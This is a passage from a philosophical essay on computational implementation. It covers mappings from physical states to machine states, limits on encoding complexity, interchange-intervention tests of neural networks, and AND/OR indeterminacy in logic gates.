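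In the half adder with the delayed wire, φ(0) is the set of all voltages under 1 volt and φ(1) is the set of all voltages over 4 volts. The machine goes from 0 to 1, so every voltage under 1 must lead to one over 4 at the next step. The circuit may in practice produce only voltages between 4.8 and 5.2, which is enough because the results must lie within φ(1) but needn't fill it. The formula also covers physical states the system never happens to enter, so the definition already includes the counterfactual condition.

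The box as described fails this definition because nothing in it changes. A slip reading 91 is the same physical state before and after the wait, and φ can't assign that state to both the question and the answer. If we add a lamp that comes on after a minute, "91, lamp off" can stand for the question and "91, lamp on" for the answer, and the formula then holds for every number. The lamp and the slip are another clock and dial, like those that caused trouble for Chalmers. The lamp behaves the same way whatever the number is, so it can't be doing the factoring.

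### One system, every program

A single system can emulate infinitely many machines even when the mappings are simple. Wolpert and Korbel sketch a proof that starts from a universal Turing machine, which takes a description p of any other machine together with an input x, and gives the output p(x) that the other machine would have given. Suppose that some physical system behaves like this. One set of its states, A, stands for pairs (p, x), and another set, B, stands for outputs. Whenever the system starts in the state for (p, x), the first state in B that it reaches is the one for p(x). The proof then goes like this:

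1. Choose any program, such as one that sorts lists, and call it p′.
2. Keep only the states in A whose program part is p′.
3. Relabel them, so that the state for (p′, x) now stands simply for x.
4. From B, keep only the states for outputs that p′ can give.
5. Start the system in the state now labelled x. The first of the remaining output states that it reaches is the one for p′(x), so under the new labels the system runs p′.

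Since p′ could have been any program, the same physics can be interpreted in infinitely many ways. The sketch matches only inputs and outputs, but Wolpert and Korbel write that, with more work, the result extends to their definition of emulation, which also covers the intermediate steps.

This is much less alarming than Putnam's result about rocks. Each reading uses different starting states, so a laptop that somebody has started on a sorting task isn't also playing chess. The encoder only attaches the same program to every input, as a person opens an application before typing, and the physics of the system then does the sorting. It seems right to say that such a system can run any program, and that doesn't make computation trivial.

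### Limits on time and memory

People who ask what a system computes nearly always assume that the mapping does no serious computation itself, though according to Wolpert and Korbel they almost never say so. Wolpert and Korbel propose to make the assumption explicit by limiting the time or memory a universal Turing machine would need for the encoding and decoding. The natural limit is polynomial, which means that the number of steps, or of bits of memory, grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. If the number of steps grows as the square of the length, doubling the length quadruples the steps.

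Trial division, which divides a number by 2, 3, 5 and so on until one of them goes in exactly, is far slower than that. It can take around 10¹⁰ divisions for a 20-digit number and 10²⁰ for a 40-digit one. But it needs very little memory, so a limit on memory alone would not rule out the box's decoder.

As far as anyone knows, the time limit does exclude the box. No published method lets an ordinary computer factor long numbers in polynomial time, but nobody has proved that none exists. If somebody found one, the decoder would fall within the limit and the box would count as a factoring machine, though nothing in it had changed. Addition raises the same difficulty without depending on an open problem. Someone could put in a slip that reads "7, 13" and decode it as "20". Adding is quick, so a polynomial limit allows the decoder to do all of it.

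Wolpert and Korbel admit that their rule has a drawback for machines that solve problems requiring more than polynomial time. We often want the encoding and decoding for these machines to be as powerful as the machines themselves. For these machines they suggest a looser rule, which permits any mapping that a fast procedure can turn into a question for the machine being emulated. But this rule appears to permit the box again. The box's decoder solves exactly the problem that a factoring machine solves, so the decoding is already a question for that machine.

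### The waterfall that plays chess

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), applies limits of this kind to a waterfall. Each starting state of the waterfall leads to a final state, and if the laws of physics are reversible, different starting states lead to different final states. Suppose that states s1, s2 and s3 lead to t1, t2 and t3 respectively. If we number the starting states 1, 2, 3 and the final states 3, 1, 2, the waterfall turns 1 into 3, 2 into 1 and 3 into 2. With enough states, we could label them in a similar way so that the waterfall would compute chess moves.

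Aaronson responds by asking how somebody would use the waterfall to choose a move. They would need an efficient procedure for turning a chess position into a starting state, and another for reading a good move off the final state. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any such procedure would solve the chess problem by itself. He conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't consult one and needs similar amounts of time and memory.

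This test by removal gives the right result for the box, since anyone who can run the decoder can factor the number without first putting it in a box. The conjecture is unproved, and it depends on a "reasonable" way of writing down the waterfall's states. Aaronson anticipates the objection that this wording assumes the conclusion, and answers that every computational problem comes with an assumption about how its inputs and outputs are written. Factoring, for example, would be trivial if whole numbers were always written as products of primes.

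A further difficulty is that limits on how computing time grows apply only to infinite families of questions. Computer scientists have proved that perfect chess on an n × n board takes more than polynomial time as n grows. Aaronson estimates that the ordinary board would take about 10⁶⁰ steps, but that is a fixed number, so a limit on growth doesn't strictly apply to it. It doesn't apply to factoring 91 alone either, because a decoder could have "7 × 13" stored. One question can also belong to several families. Aaronson's example is whether 432,150 is composite, which is hard for people if they treat it as a question about large numbers in general, and very easy if they treat it as a question about numbers ending in 0.

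Aaronson's other suggestion deals with the slip that reads "7, 13". Computer scientists wanted to identify the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time by asking which of them all the others translate into. But if the translation may itself take polynomial time, every one of these problems counts as hardest, because the translator can solve the original problem without using the one it is translating into. They therefore restricted the translator, typically to a working memory too small to hold even a copy of the input. Aaronson concludes that a claim that a waterfall is equivalent to a chess program means something only if the translation between them uses a method too weak to solve either problem.

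How weak the method must be depends on the problem. For the half adder, even a tiny program is too strong, because adding two binary digits is no harder than reading two lamps. We could instead require the mapping to read each toggle and each lamp separately. The real circuit still adds under this rule, whichever way we label high and low. A pair of toggles with no circuit doesn't add, because the ones digit of the answer depends on both toggles and can't be read from either one alone.

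### Short descriptions

One can also judge a mapping by how long it takes to state. Tyler Millhouse's *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (2019) treats a computational interpretation as a pair of mappings, one from physical states to machine states and the other from the machine's inputs to interventions on the physical system. The interpretation must preserve the machine's counterfactuals, and Millhouse chooses between rivals by their simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the best mapping as the one that minimises the length of the shortest program that returns the computational description when given the physical one.

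Length and time can come apart, as three decoders show:

| Decoder | Length of the description | Time to read one state |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage under 1 is 0, over 4 is 1 | One line | One comparison |
| Factor the slip by trial division | A few lines | Enormous for long numbers |
| Look the slip up in a table of factors | Enormous for long numbers | Short |

A limit on the mapping's length would therefore allow one that does trial division, and a limit on reading time would allow the table. Millhouse's criterion does better because it compares interpretations. "The box stores a number" ranks above "the box factors a number" since it needs no factoring program. But shortness alone isn't enough, because the simplest mapping assigns every physical state to the single state of a machine that never changes, and we don't usually want to choose that one.

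Mapping the states of Putnam's rock to a word processor's run exceeds a limit on either the mapping's length or the computing needed to apply it. We can list which rock state goes with each step, but the list grows with the run. We can instead give a short rule that generates the list, but the obvious rule is to run the word processor. Neither limit does much to exclude mappings to a machine with a simple pattern. If a rock in an oven warms by a degree a minute, it runs a machine that alternates between two states under the rule "even temperatures are 0, odd temperatures are 1", which is short and quick to apply.

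### A fact about the system, or about us?

Wolpert and Korbel limit how slow the encoding and decoding can be, mainly because people need to set the system up and read its answer in a reasonable time. On that view, a being with unlimited time could treat the box as a factoring machine. Aaronson goes further and describes his conjecture as a way to show, independently of any observer, that waterfalls have nothing to do with chess.

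He is right that the speed of a given decoder is a mathematical matter and doesn't depend on anybody's interests. But somebody still has to choose the limit and the notation from which we start counting steps. *Computation in Context* similarly argues that a system implements a computation only relative to a labelling scheme, though there can be good, non-arbitrary grounds for using one scheme instead of another.

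Some of those grounds may lie inside the system. In the half adder with the delayed wire, the circuit itself responds differently to high and low voltages, so an onlooker who groups voltages that way is following a difference that already affects what happens next. Nothing in the box responds to the 7 in 91. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a related habit among neuroscientists, who often look for information they can recover as a weighted sum of neural activity, on the assumption that later parts of the brain could easily read it out too. This makes the limit depend on what the rest of the system can use, which seems a better basis than human patience. Such a limit is hard to apply to a brain, because nobody can record and alter all of its parts, as researchers can with an artificial neural network.

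### Swapping states between two runs

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units, and the value of each unit depends on the values in the layer before. Researchers train a network by adjusting the strengths of its connections until it gives the right outputs, so nobody decides in advance which units will stand for what. When researchers then look for a simple algorithm that the trained network implements, they have to choose how to map the network's states to the algorithm's states, just as philosophers do when they ask what a rock computes.

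Geiger and colleagues use a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if either both pairs match or neither does. Two circles and two smiling faces get a "yes", and so do a circle with a square and a smile with a frown. An obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches (call the result B1), then whether the second pair matches (B2), and answers "yes" if B1 and B2 agree.

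To test whether a network really uses this algorithm, researchers carry out an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, called the base, but give one internal variable the value that it takes on another input, the source:

| Run | First pair | Second pair | B1 | B2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | circle, circle | smile, frown | match | no match | no |
| Source | circle, square | smile, smile | no match | match | no |
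| Base, with B2 from the source | circle, circle | smile, frown | match | match | yes |

During the source run, they record the network activity that supposedly stands for B2, then paste it into the base run. If the mapping is correct, the network should now answer "yes", although it answers "no" to both original inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the answer predicted by the algorithm. For a question with two equally common answers, guessing would score about 50%.

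Geiger and colleagues build a small network by hand in which the mapping is easy to see. Two units respond to the first pair of inputs, x₁ and x₂. One has the value x₁ − x₂ and the other x₂ − x₁, with negative results set to 0. If the inputs match, both units are at 0; otherwise one is higher than the other. The mapping therefore labels states in which the two units are equal "match" and all other states "no match".

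Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this neatly. In earlier work on this task, Geiger and other colleagues found no set of individual units that corresponded to B1 or B2. They found a match only after rotating the space of a layer's activity, which means reading weighted sums of units instead of single units. Geiger, Harding and Icard include this step in their definition of implementation. A system implements an algorithm if some reversible translation of the system's variables, followed by a grouping, makes every intervention on the algorithm correspond to one on the system. The definition doesn't specify which translations to allow.

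That choice matters a great deal, as another of their circuits shows. One gate checks whether the first pair matches, but no other gate uses its result. A second gate works out the final answer directly from all four inputs. No part of the circuit checks the second pair, yet we can deduce B2 from the other two results, because a final "yes" means that either both pairs match or neither does. With that deduction built into the translation, the circuit implements the three-step algorithm. But an experimenter who wants to set B1 to "no match" has to rewire the second gate as well as change a value. The translation now seems to do the computing that the missing part would have done.

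### Mappings that learn the task themselves

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions and with no limit on the translation, a network that already solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs form a list, even if an endless one, that no layer loses any information about the input, and that every layer has, for each possible output, some state that leads to it. It also assumes that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Under these assumptions, the network passes every interchange test whose swapped values come from actual inputs or from earlier swaps of the same kind.

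The proof works because each layer still contains the whole input. The translation can therefore distinguish every combination of swapped values and send each one to a state from which the later layers happen to give the required answer. There are uncountably many such states and only countably many combinations, so the states never run out. A layer that preserves the input has the same role as Chalmers's row of pebbles, which recorded every input while the mapping determined what the record meant.

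A proof that a mapping exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained small networks, with three layers of 16 units, on the task with two pairs. They then trained three kinds of mapping, which read single units, weighted sums of units (linear mappings), or the output of a second, reversible neural network (non-linear mappings). The fit to the three-step algorithm became much worse in the third layer with linear mappings, but was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear ones.

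They then tried the same thing on untrained networks, whose connections still had random strengths, and the most complex mappings scored over 80%. They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on a task about names. In a typical example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to somebody, and the model has to supply the name Juana. The algorithm for this task has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Non-linear mappings scored 100% on untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable connection strengths).

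An untrained model can't do this task, so the ability must have come from something else, most likely the mapping, which Sutter and colleagues had trained with two passes over a million swaps. The untrained model preserved its input, and the mapping learned to use it to do the task.

One candidate algorithm for the task with two pairs copies the first object and works out the rest in a single step. All three kinds of mapping failed on this algorithm, with the fit staying around 50%. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear mapping on only 1,000 examples of it, the mapping scored over 99% on those same examples. They suspect their mapping network was too small to learn the complicated function that the proof describes. A mapping of limited size can therefore do less in practice than the theorem implies.

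The clearest evidence comes from networks whose algorithm the researchers knew, because they had trained it in. Let P, Q and R each say whether one of three pairs matches. The formulas "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)" always give the same answer, but they have different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use the first formula and others to use the second, and then tested both formulas on each. These were the scores in the second layer:

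| Formula trained into the network | Linear mapping, correct formula | Linear mapping, rival formula | Non-linear mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | about 100% | about 75% | almost no difference between the two |
| Q and (P or R) | about 100% | about 65% | perfect for both |

So the researchers recovered a fact about how these networks worked only when they limited the mapping. That is good evidence that such limits can reflect more than human convenience. It doesn't show that linear mappings are always the right ones, because a network might store something in a form that no weighted sum can recover. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences this way. Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards linear mappings for the language models they tested but can't formally justify this.

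### Too many simple mappings

Restricting the mapping doesn't always leave a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to search thoroughly, in two ways, for explanations of how it did this.

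In one search, the researchers found 85 parts of the network that gave all the right answers with everything else removed. They then tried to read each unit in such a part as a logic gate, by dividing its values into a group for 0 and a group for 1. This gave an average of about 536 consistent readings for each part, not counting readings that merely swap 0 and 1. In the other search, they began with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where interchange interventions worked perfectly. They found 159 mappings that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

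The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of readings in the first search rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings in the second rose from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping.

These mappings are very different from those Sutter and colleagues used on untrained models. A rule that divides a unit's values into two groups is short and quick to apply, so limits on time or length wouldn't exclude it. Méloux and colleagues also considered preferring the explanation with the fewest parts, but found that this didn't single one out. They doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it involves one more unit than its rival.

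The simplicity of the task probably accounts for some of the excess explanations. Two binary inputs have only four combinations, so apart from some added noise, each unit takes only four values that an interpretation has to fit. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Still, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem extends beyond the very smallest cases. Nobody has shown whether it persists in large language models, where a complete search is impossible.

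### Does the mapping work on new cases?

Geiger and colleagues respond to these results by separating implementation from explanation. They are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm under any reversible translation, because the translation shows how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do in untested cases. For example, if a child solves the task with two pairs by comparing matches and can tell up from down, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces.

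Sutter and colleagues ran this kind of test on their largest language model. In the main experiment, the sentences used to train the mapping and those used to test it contained the same names. When the test sentences used completely different names, the non-linear mapping no longer fitted the untrained model, but it still fitted the trained model perfectly. The linear mapping fitted the trained model reasonably well. This difference between the two models doesn't depend on anyone's interests, even if people looked for it because they were interested in prediction.

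However, testing new cases won't expose every mapping that does the computing itself. A decoder that uses trial division is right even about numbers never put in the box, so the box and decoder together generalise perfectly. Changing the system exposes this decoder, because it would work just as well on a number written on a blackboard. The mapping for the names, by contrast, stopped working when Sutter and colleagues replaced the trained model with an untrained one.

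## Can one device compute two functions at once?

Two different mappings of the same device can be equally good, with both short, quick to apply and true to everything the device would do. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. Voltages from 0.2 to 0.7 V count as low, and those from 1.0 to 1.5 V count as high. The output is high if both inputs are high, and otherwise it is low.

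| First input | Second input | Output | High = 1, low = 0 | High = 0, low = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high is read as 1, the gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. If low is read as 1, the gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially the same example in about 1950.

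The stronger conditions on mappings don't help us choose between AND and OR, because the gate meets them under either reading. The inputs cause the output, the gate would respond correctly to inputs it never receives, each input has its own wire, and reading a wire takes one comparison. *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2026) uses "indeterminacy" for cases where a system potentially computes several functions and there is no fact of the matter about which one it is computing. An engineer could know everything about the gate's voltages and still have no reason to call it an AND gate instead of an OR gate.

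### Exchanging 0 and 1

Suppose a device computes the function f under one labelling, and x stands for all its inputs. To find what it computes when we exchange 0 and 1 everywhere, we translate the new input labels back into the old ones, apply f, and then exchange the label of the result. The new function g is therefore:

```
g(x) = not f(not x)
```

Here "not x" means flipping every digit of x. If f is AND, then g(a, b) is "not (not a and not b)", which is true whenever at least one of a and b is true, so g is OR. Logicians call g the dual of f. *Long-arm functional individuation of computation* (Fresco, 2021) gives two more dual pairs, NAND and NOR (the negations of AND and OR), and XOR (exclusive or) and its negation XNOR.

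Some functions are their own duals. A NOT gate turns high into low and low into high, so it is still a NOT gate if we exchange the labels.

The half adder is not its own dual. The lamp swap at the start of the report exchanged the roles of the two lamps, but here we keep the red lamp as the twos digit and exchange 0 and 1 on all the toggles and lamps:

| Toggles | Red lamp, green lamp | High = 1 | High = 0 |
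|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low, low | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 3 |
| low, high | low, high | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 2 |
| high, low | low, high | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 2 |
| high, high | high, low | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 1 |

The relabelled circuit always gives an answer that is one too high. A full adder, by contrast, is a circuit that adds three binary digits, the third being a "carry-in" from the column to its right. It survives the exchange:

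| Two digits and carry-in | Twos digit, ones digit | High = 1 | High = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low, low | low, low | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| low, low, high | low, high | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| low, high, low | low, high | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| high, low, low | low, high | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| low, high, high | high, low | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |
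| high, low, high | high, low | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |
| high, high, low | high, low | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |
| high, high, high | high, high | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |

Every sum the full adder gives is right under both labellings. If k of the three inputs are 1 under the old labelling, 3 − k of them are 1 under the new one, and flipping both digits of the answer also turns k into 3 − k. The half adder makes errors under the new labelling because it behaves like a full adder whose carry-in is always low. Low now means 1, so the circuit adds an extra 1 each time.

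Relabelling therefore changes what some devices compute but not others. A self-dual device still computes the same function only if we swap the labels everywhere. If high means 1 at the input of a NOT gate and 0 at its output, the gate seems to pass on its input unchanged. Fresco and colleagues require consistent labels throughout a device. This requirement is natural when one gate's output is the next gate's input, but less obviously so when the inputs are switches and the outputs are lamps.

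### How many circuits are ambiguous?

Fresco and colleagues point out that any circuit made only of self-dual parts is itself self-dual. But a self-dual circuit can also be made of parts that are not self-dual. For example, engineers commonly build a full adder from two XOR gates, two AND gates and an OR gate. Relabelling changes the function of all five gates, but the whole circuit still adds.

Self-dual functions are rare among functions with many inputs. A function of n binary inputs has 2ⁿ rows in its truth table, and we can choose the output in each row freely. If the function is self-dual, the output for 001 determines the output for 110, and likewise for every other pair of opposite rows, so we can choose only half the outputs. The share of functions that are self-dual is therefore:

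```
2^(2^(n−1)) / 2^(2^n)
```

This is a quarter for two inputs and 1 in 65,536 for five.

Counting functions isn't the same as counting devices, because one device can serve for both a function and its dual. Fresco and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem about collections of circuits in which exactly one circuit computes each function, and each circuit computes only one function and its dual. For small numbers of inputs, their formula gives:

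| Inputs | Functions | Self-dual functions | Circuits needed | Circuits that are ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| 3 | 256 | 16 | 136 | 120 (88%) |
| 4 | 65,536 | 256 | 32,896 | 32,640 (99%) |

In his book and in *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018), Shagrir instead takes the result to show that the rival functions are almost never equivalent in a system with five or more dual gates. But the published theorems are about the number of inputs, and the number of gates matters much less. A chain of a thousand NOT gates has one input and is self-dual. The usual full adder is also self-dual, and it has exactly five gates that change under relabelling.

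The theorems also give every function equal weight, but people don't choose functions at random when they design circuits. Useful functions might be self-dual more often than the percentages suggest. Addition with a carry, for example, is self-dual. Fresco and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't covered all circuits, and conclude only that anyone who expects ambiguity to disappear in larger systems now has to show why.

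### A gate with three voltage levels

Shagrir describes a gate that is ambiguous even if we agree that higher voltages mean 1. Its voltages are low (0–3 volts), middle (4–6) or high (7–10). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle in every other case. To treat this as a gate with two symbols, we have to group the middle voltages with either the low ones or the high ones:

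| First input | Second input | Output | Middle grouped with low | Middle grouped with high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high | middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high | low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle | high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle | middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle | low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
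| low | high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low | middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Grouping middle with low gives AND, and grouping middle with high gives OR. The gate's physics rules out the third grouping, which puts high and low together and leaves middle on its own. Two high inputs give a high output, but a high and a low input give a middle one. Under this grouping, the same pair of input symbols would therefore lead to two different output symbols, so the square relating physical and machine states wouldn't commute.

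### Why grouping goes deeper than labelling

*On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* (Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, 2022) calls uncertainty about labels "interpretative" and uncertainty about groups "functional". A device can have one without the other. For example, an ordinary electronic gate may have an obvious division into high and low voltages but still allow two labellings.

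A supporter of the syntactic approach can answer the labelling problem fairly easily. Relabelling doesn't change which physical states count as the same or which lead to which, so the supporter can say that AND and OR are two names for a single pattern. The reader who wrote that a red-adder and a green-adder do the same calculation made a similar reply about the lamps.

This reply doesn't work for grouping in general, though the three-level gate above is a poor example because AND and OR have the same pattern. Another of Shagrir's gates is a better example. Its output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and middle otherwise. Grouping middle with low makes it an XOR gate, and grouping middle with high makes it an OR gate. No exchange of symbols turns XOR into OR, because XOR gives two 0s and two 1s over its four pairs of inputs, whereas OR gives one 0 and three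 1s. The gate therefore has two formal patterns, and anyone who thinks the formal pattern determines the computation has to say whether it performs one computation or both.

If we feed the same two inputs to both of these three-level gates and group the middle level with low, we get a half adder. The AND gate gives the twos digit of the sum and the XOR gate gives the ones digit. If we group the middle level with high instead, both gates are OR gates.

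More complicated machines have the same problem. Shagrir argues that for any structured automaton, one could use gates like these to build a system that implements it and also implements a different automaton with as many gates and as much memory. He doesn't claim that ordinary devices are like this, and accepts that such a system might be expensive and inefficient. But if he is right, Chalmers's reply to the rock example doesn't solve this problem, because it relied on how hard it is to implement a complex automaton by accident.

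Anderson and Piccinini's test of equal information might help with some of these gates. In the three-level AND/OR gate, a low output means that both inputs were low, but an AND gate's output of 0 leaves open whether one input was 1. That seems to count against grouping low with middle. However, a third gate of Shagrir's seems to pass the test. Its output is always the lower of its two input levels, so it is an AND gate under either grouping. But when both inputs are at the middle level, the gate takes 0, 0 to 0 under one grouping and 1, 1 to 1 under the other, so it is still unclear which of these it has computed.

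Papayannopoulos and colleagues connect both kinds of uncertainty with older puzzles. They trace Putnam's argument about rocks to unlimited grouping, and "deviant encodings" to unlimited interpretation. Such encodings make a simple machine appear to solve very hard problems, as the decoder did for the box that seemed to factor numbers.

### Wiring the device into a larger machine

Gates rarely work alone, so we might expect their surroundings to settle what they compute. A slide rule, for example, adds two lengths, but people use it to multiply because its marks are spaced logarithmically. Adding lengths of 2 and 3 to get 5 can stand for multiplying 2² by 2³ to get 2⁵. The movement of the sliding parts fits both descriptions, but the printed scale supports describing it as multiplication.

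Fresco and colleagues find the same ambiguity in a neuron that helps locusts escape from approaching objects. The neuroscientist Fabrizio Gabbiani and colleagues asked whether the neuron adds or multiplies signals about the object's size and speed, and found that addition didn't fit its firing rates. Their evidence suggests that the neuron's branches compress the incoming signals, at least one of them logarithmically. The signals then add up where the branches meet, and the part of the cell that starts the firing roughly exponentiates the total. Together, these steps approximate multiplication.

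So the experiments support multiplication as a description of the whole neuron. The place where the branches meet still fits both descriptions, and it could be used for addition if the parts around it were different. Fresco and colleagues also concede that the argument may apply again to the surrounding parts. In that case, scientists may be able to say only that if the surroundings compute one function, this part computes another. That may be enough in practice. Papayannopoulos and colleagues argue in *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science* that scientists can still choose one computational description, using the methods they use to choose between theories that fit the same evidence.

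In *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, Shagrir describes a two-voltage gate connected to a mechanical arm with a touch sensor on each side. The gate's output is high if either input is high. In one arrangement, touch produces a high voltage and a high output moves the arm, so the arm moves if something touches either side. In the other, touch produces a low voltage and a low output moves the arm, so the arm moves only if something touches both sides. OR seems to explain the arm's behavior in the first arrangement and AND in the second, though the gate is the same.

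The philosopher Frances Egan, in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, answers that the difference is purely causal. She argues that once we have specified how the gate behaves under each voltage, nothing about its computation is indeterminate. She is right that the wiring fully explains how the arm behaves, but it doesn't force us to use 1 for "touched" and "moving". If 1 means "untouched" and "still", the first arrangement computes AND, because the arm stays still only if both sides are untouched. We still have to choose labels, now for touches and movements instead of voltages, but the choice seems much less important because "moves if either side is touched" and "stays still only if neither is" describe the same behaviour.

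A gate's effects may not settle how we should group its output levels. Suppose the three-level AND/OR gate drives an arm that moves only when the output is high. Low and middle outputs then have the same effect, which gives us a reason to group them and call the gate an AND gate. Shagrir replies that a closer look might show that a middle output moves the arm a little. We would then have to decide whether a small movement counts as moving, and the gate is an AND gate if it doesn't and an OR gate if it does. Considering what the arm's movement achieves may not help either. If only a large movement reaches the apples, that favours AND, but a medium one might reach some small apples.

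Wiring therefore removes the ambiguity only where some later part responds in the same way to two of the three levels, and even then the answer holds only relative to that part. Suppose the gate is connected to an arm that moves only on a high output and a lamp that lights on a middle or high one. If each input is either low or high, the arm moves when both inputs are high and the lamp lights when at least one is. The gate then computes AND for the arm and OR for the lamp at the same time, and neither result depends on how an observer groups the levels. Where every later part responds differently to each of the three levels, the wiring gives no such reason to prefer one grouping. Shagrir argues that what the voltages represent must then settle the grouping, while his critics appeal to the gate's physical structure or its function.

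## Do computing states have to mean something?

The semantic approach contains two claims, and some philosophers accept only one of them. The weak semantic claim is that a system computes only if some of its states represent something. The strong semantic claim is that what those states represent also helps determine which computation the system performs.

Jerry Fodor's slogan, "no computation without representation", expresses the weak claim, but Fodor rejected the strong one. Shagrir reports that in 1975 Fodor denied that the solar system computes but thought that people might. But Fodor held that once a system has representations, their form alone determines which computation it performs. On this view, two machines that manipulate the same marks by the same rules perform the same computation, even if the marks stand for sheep in one and stars in the other. Shagrir accepts both claims.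 He sees little sense in accepting the strong claim without the weak one, because if content always helps determine which computation a system performs, a system without content performs no computation.

In *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, Rescorla rejects the weak claim but thinks content matters to some computations. Gualtiero Piccinini, whose theory relies on the functions of a system's parts, thinks it matters to none.

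| | Must every computing system represent something? | Does content help determine what it computes? |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor | Yes | No |
| Shagrir | Yes | Yes |
| Rescorla | No | Sometimes |
| Piccinini | No | No |

Content in this debate has a direction, in the sense that a map is about a town but not the reverse. It need not be a thought or have the structure of a sentence. Shagrir also thinks that the content of computing states always allows for error. If a state that represents cows comes on when a horse is standing in poor light, we say that the state misrepresents the horse as a cow, not that it represented cows-or-horses all along.

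### Shagrir's main argument

The gate with the touch sensors and the mechanical arm shows how the strong claim is supposed to work. Its output is high if either input is high. Touch gives a high voltage in one setting and a low voltage in the other, and the voltage that signals touch also moves the arm. In Shagrir's telling, the voltages also represent different things in the two settings:

| | Touch gives high voltage | Touch gives low voltage |
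|---|---|---|
| High input | Touch on that side | No touch on that side |
| Low input | No touch on that side | Touch on that side |
| High output | Touch on at least one side | At least one side untouched |
| Low output | No touch on either side | Touch on both sides |
| Function computed | OR | AND |

Shagrir's book states the argument in general terms. Applied to the arm, it goes like this:

1. A physical system can implement several abstract machines at once. The gate implements OR if high is 1 and AND if low is 1.
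2. When we classify systems by what they compute, we may count one of these machines in one setting and another in a different setting. OR explains the arm's movement in the first setting, and AND explains it in the second.
3. Something must therefore determine which machine counts in a given setting. It can't be the gate's own physical make-up, which is the same in both.
4. What determines this is, at least in part, what the system's states represent.

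The conclusion is that classifying a system by what it computes takes content into account.

One could object that nothing further has to determine the answer. An iron bar and a wooden bar that are both at 20 degrees have the same temperature, and no extra fact is needed to pick out temperature from their other properties. Shagrir agrees and says the same of implementation. The gate implements both machines, and an extra fact is needed only if we also say that it computes one of them and not the other.

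Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo deny that we ever have to say this. They identify the gate's computation with the whole pattern in its table of voltages, and treat AND and OR as further descriptions that people may find useful. Shagrir objects that this makes it too hard for two devices to perform the same computation. Suppose a factory makes a batch of sensors that all do their job by the same two-valued rule, and someone later discovers that a few also distinguish a third voltage level. On Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo's view, those few perform a different computation from the rest, although they do the job in the same way. Dewhurst says he is unsure how best to answer this objection.

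I find premise 4 the hardest to defend, because the wiring might settle the matter without any help from meaning. Shagrir tests it with a case in which wiring and meaning disagree. Take the three-level gate that is an AND gate if we group middle with low and an OR gate if we group middle with high. Suppose that middle and high outputs both represent oranges and a low output represents apples, but only a high output moves the arm:

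| Output | What it represents | What the arm does | 
|---|---|---|
| High | Orange | Moves |
| Middle | Orange | Stays still |
| Low | Apple | Stays still |

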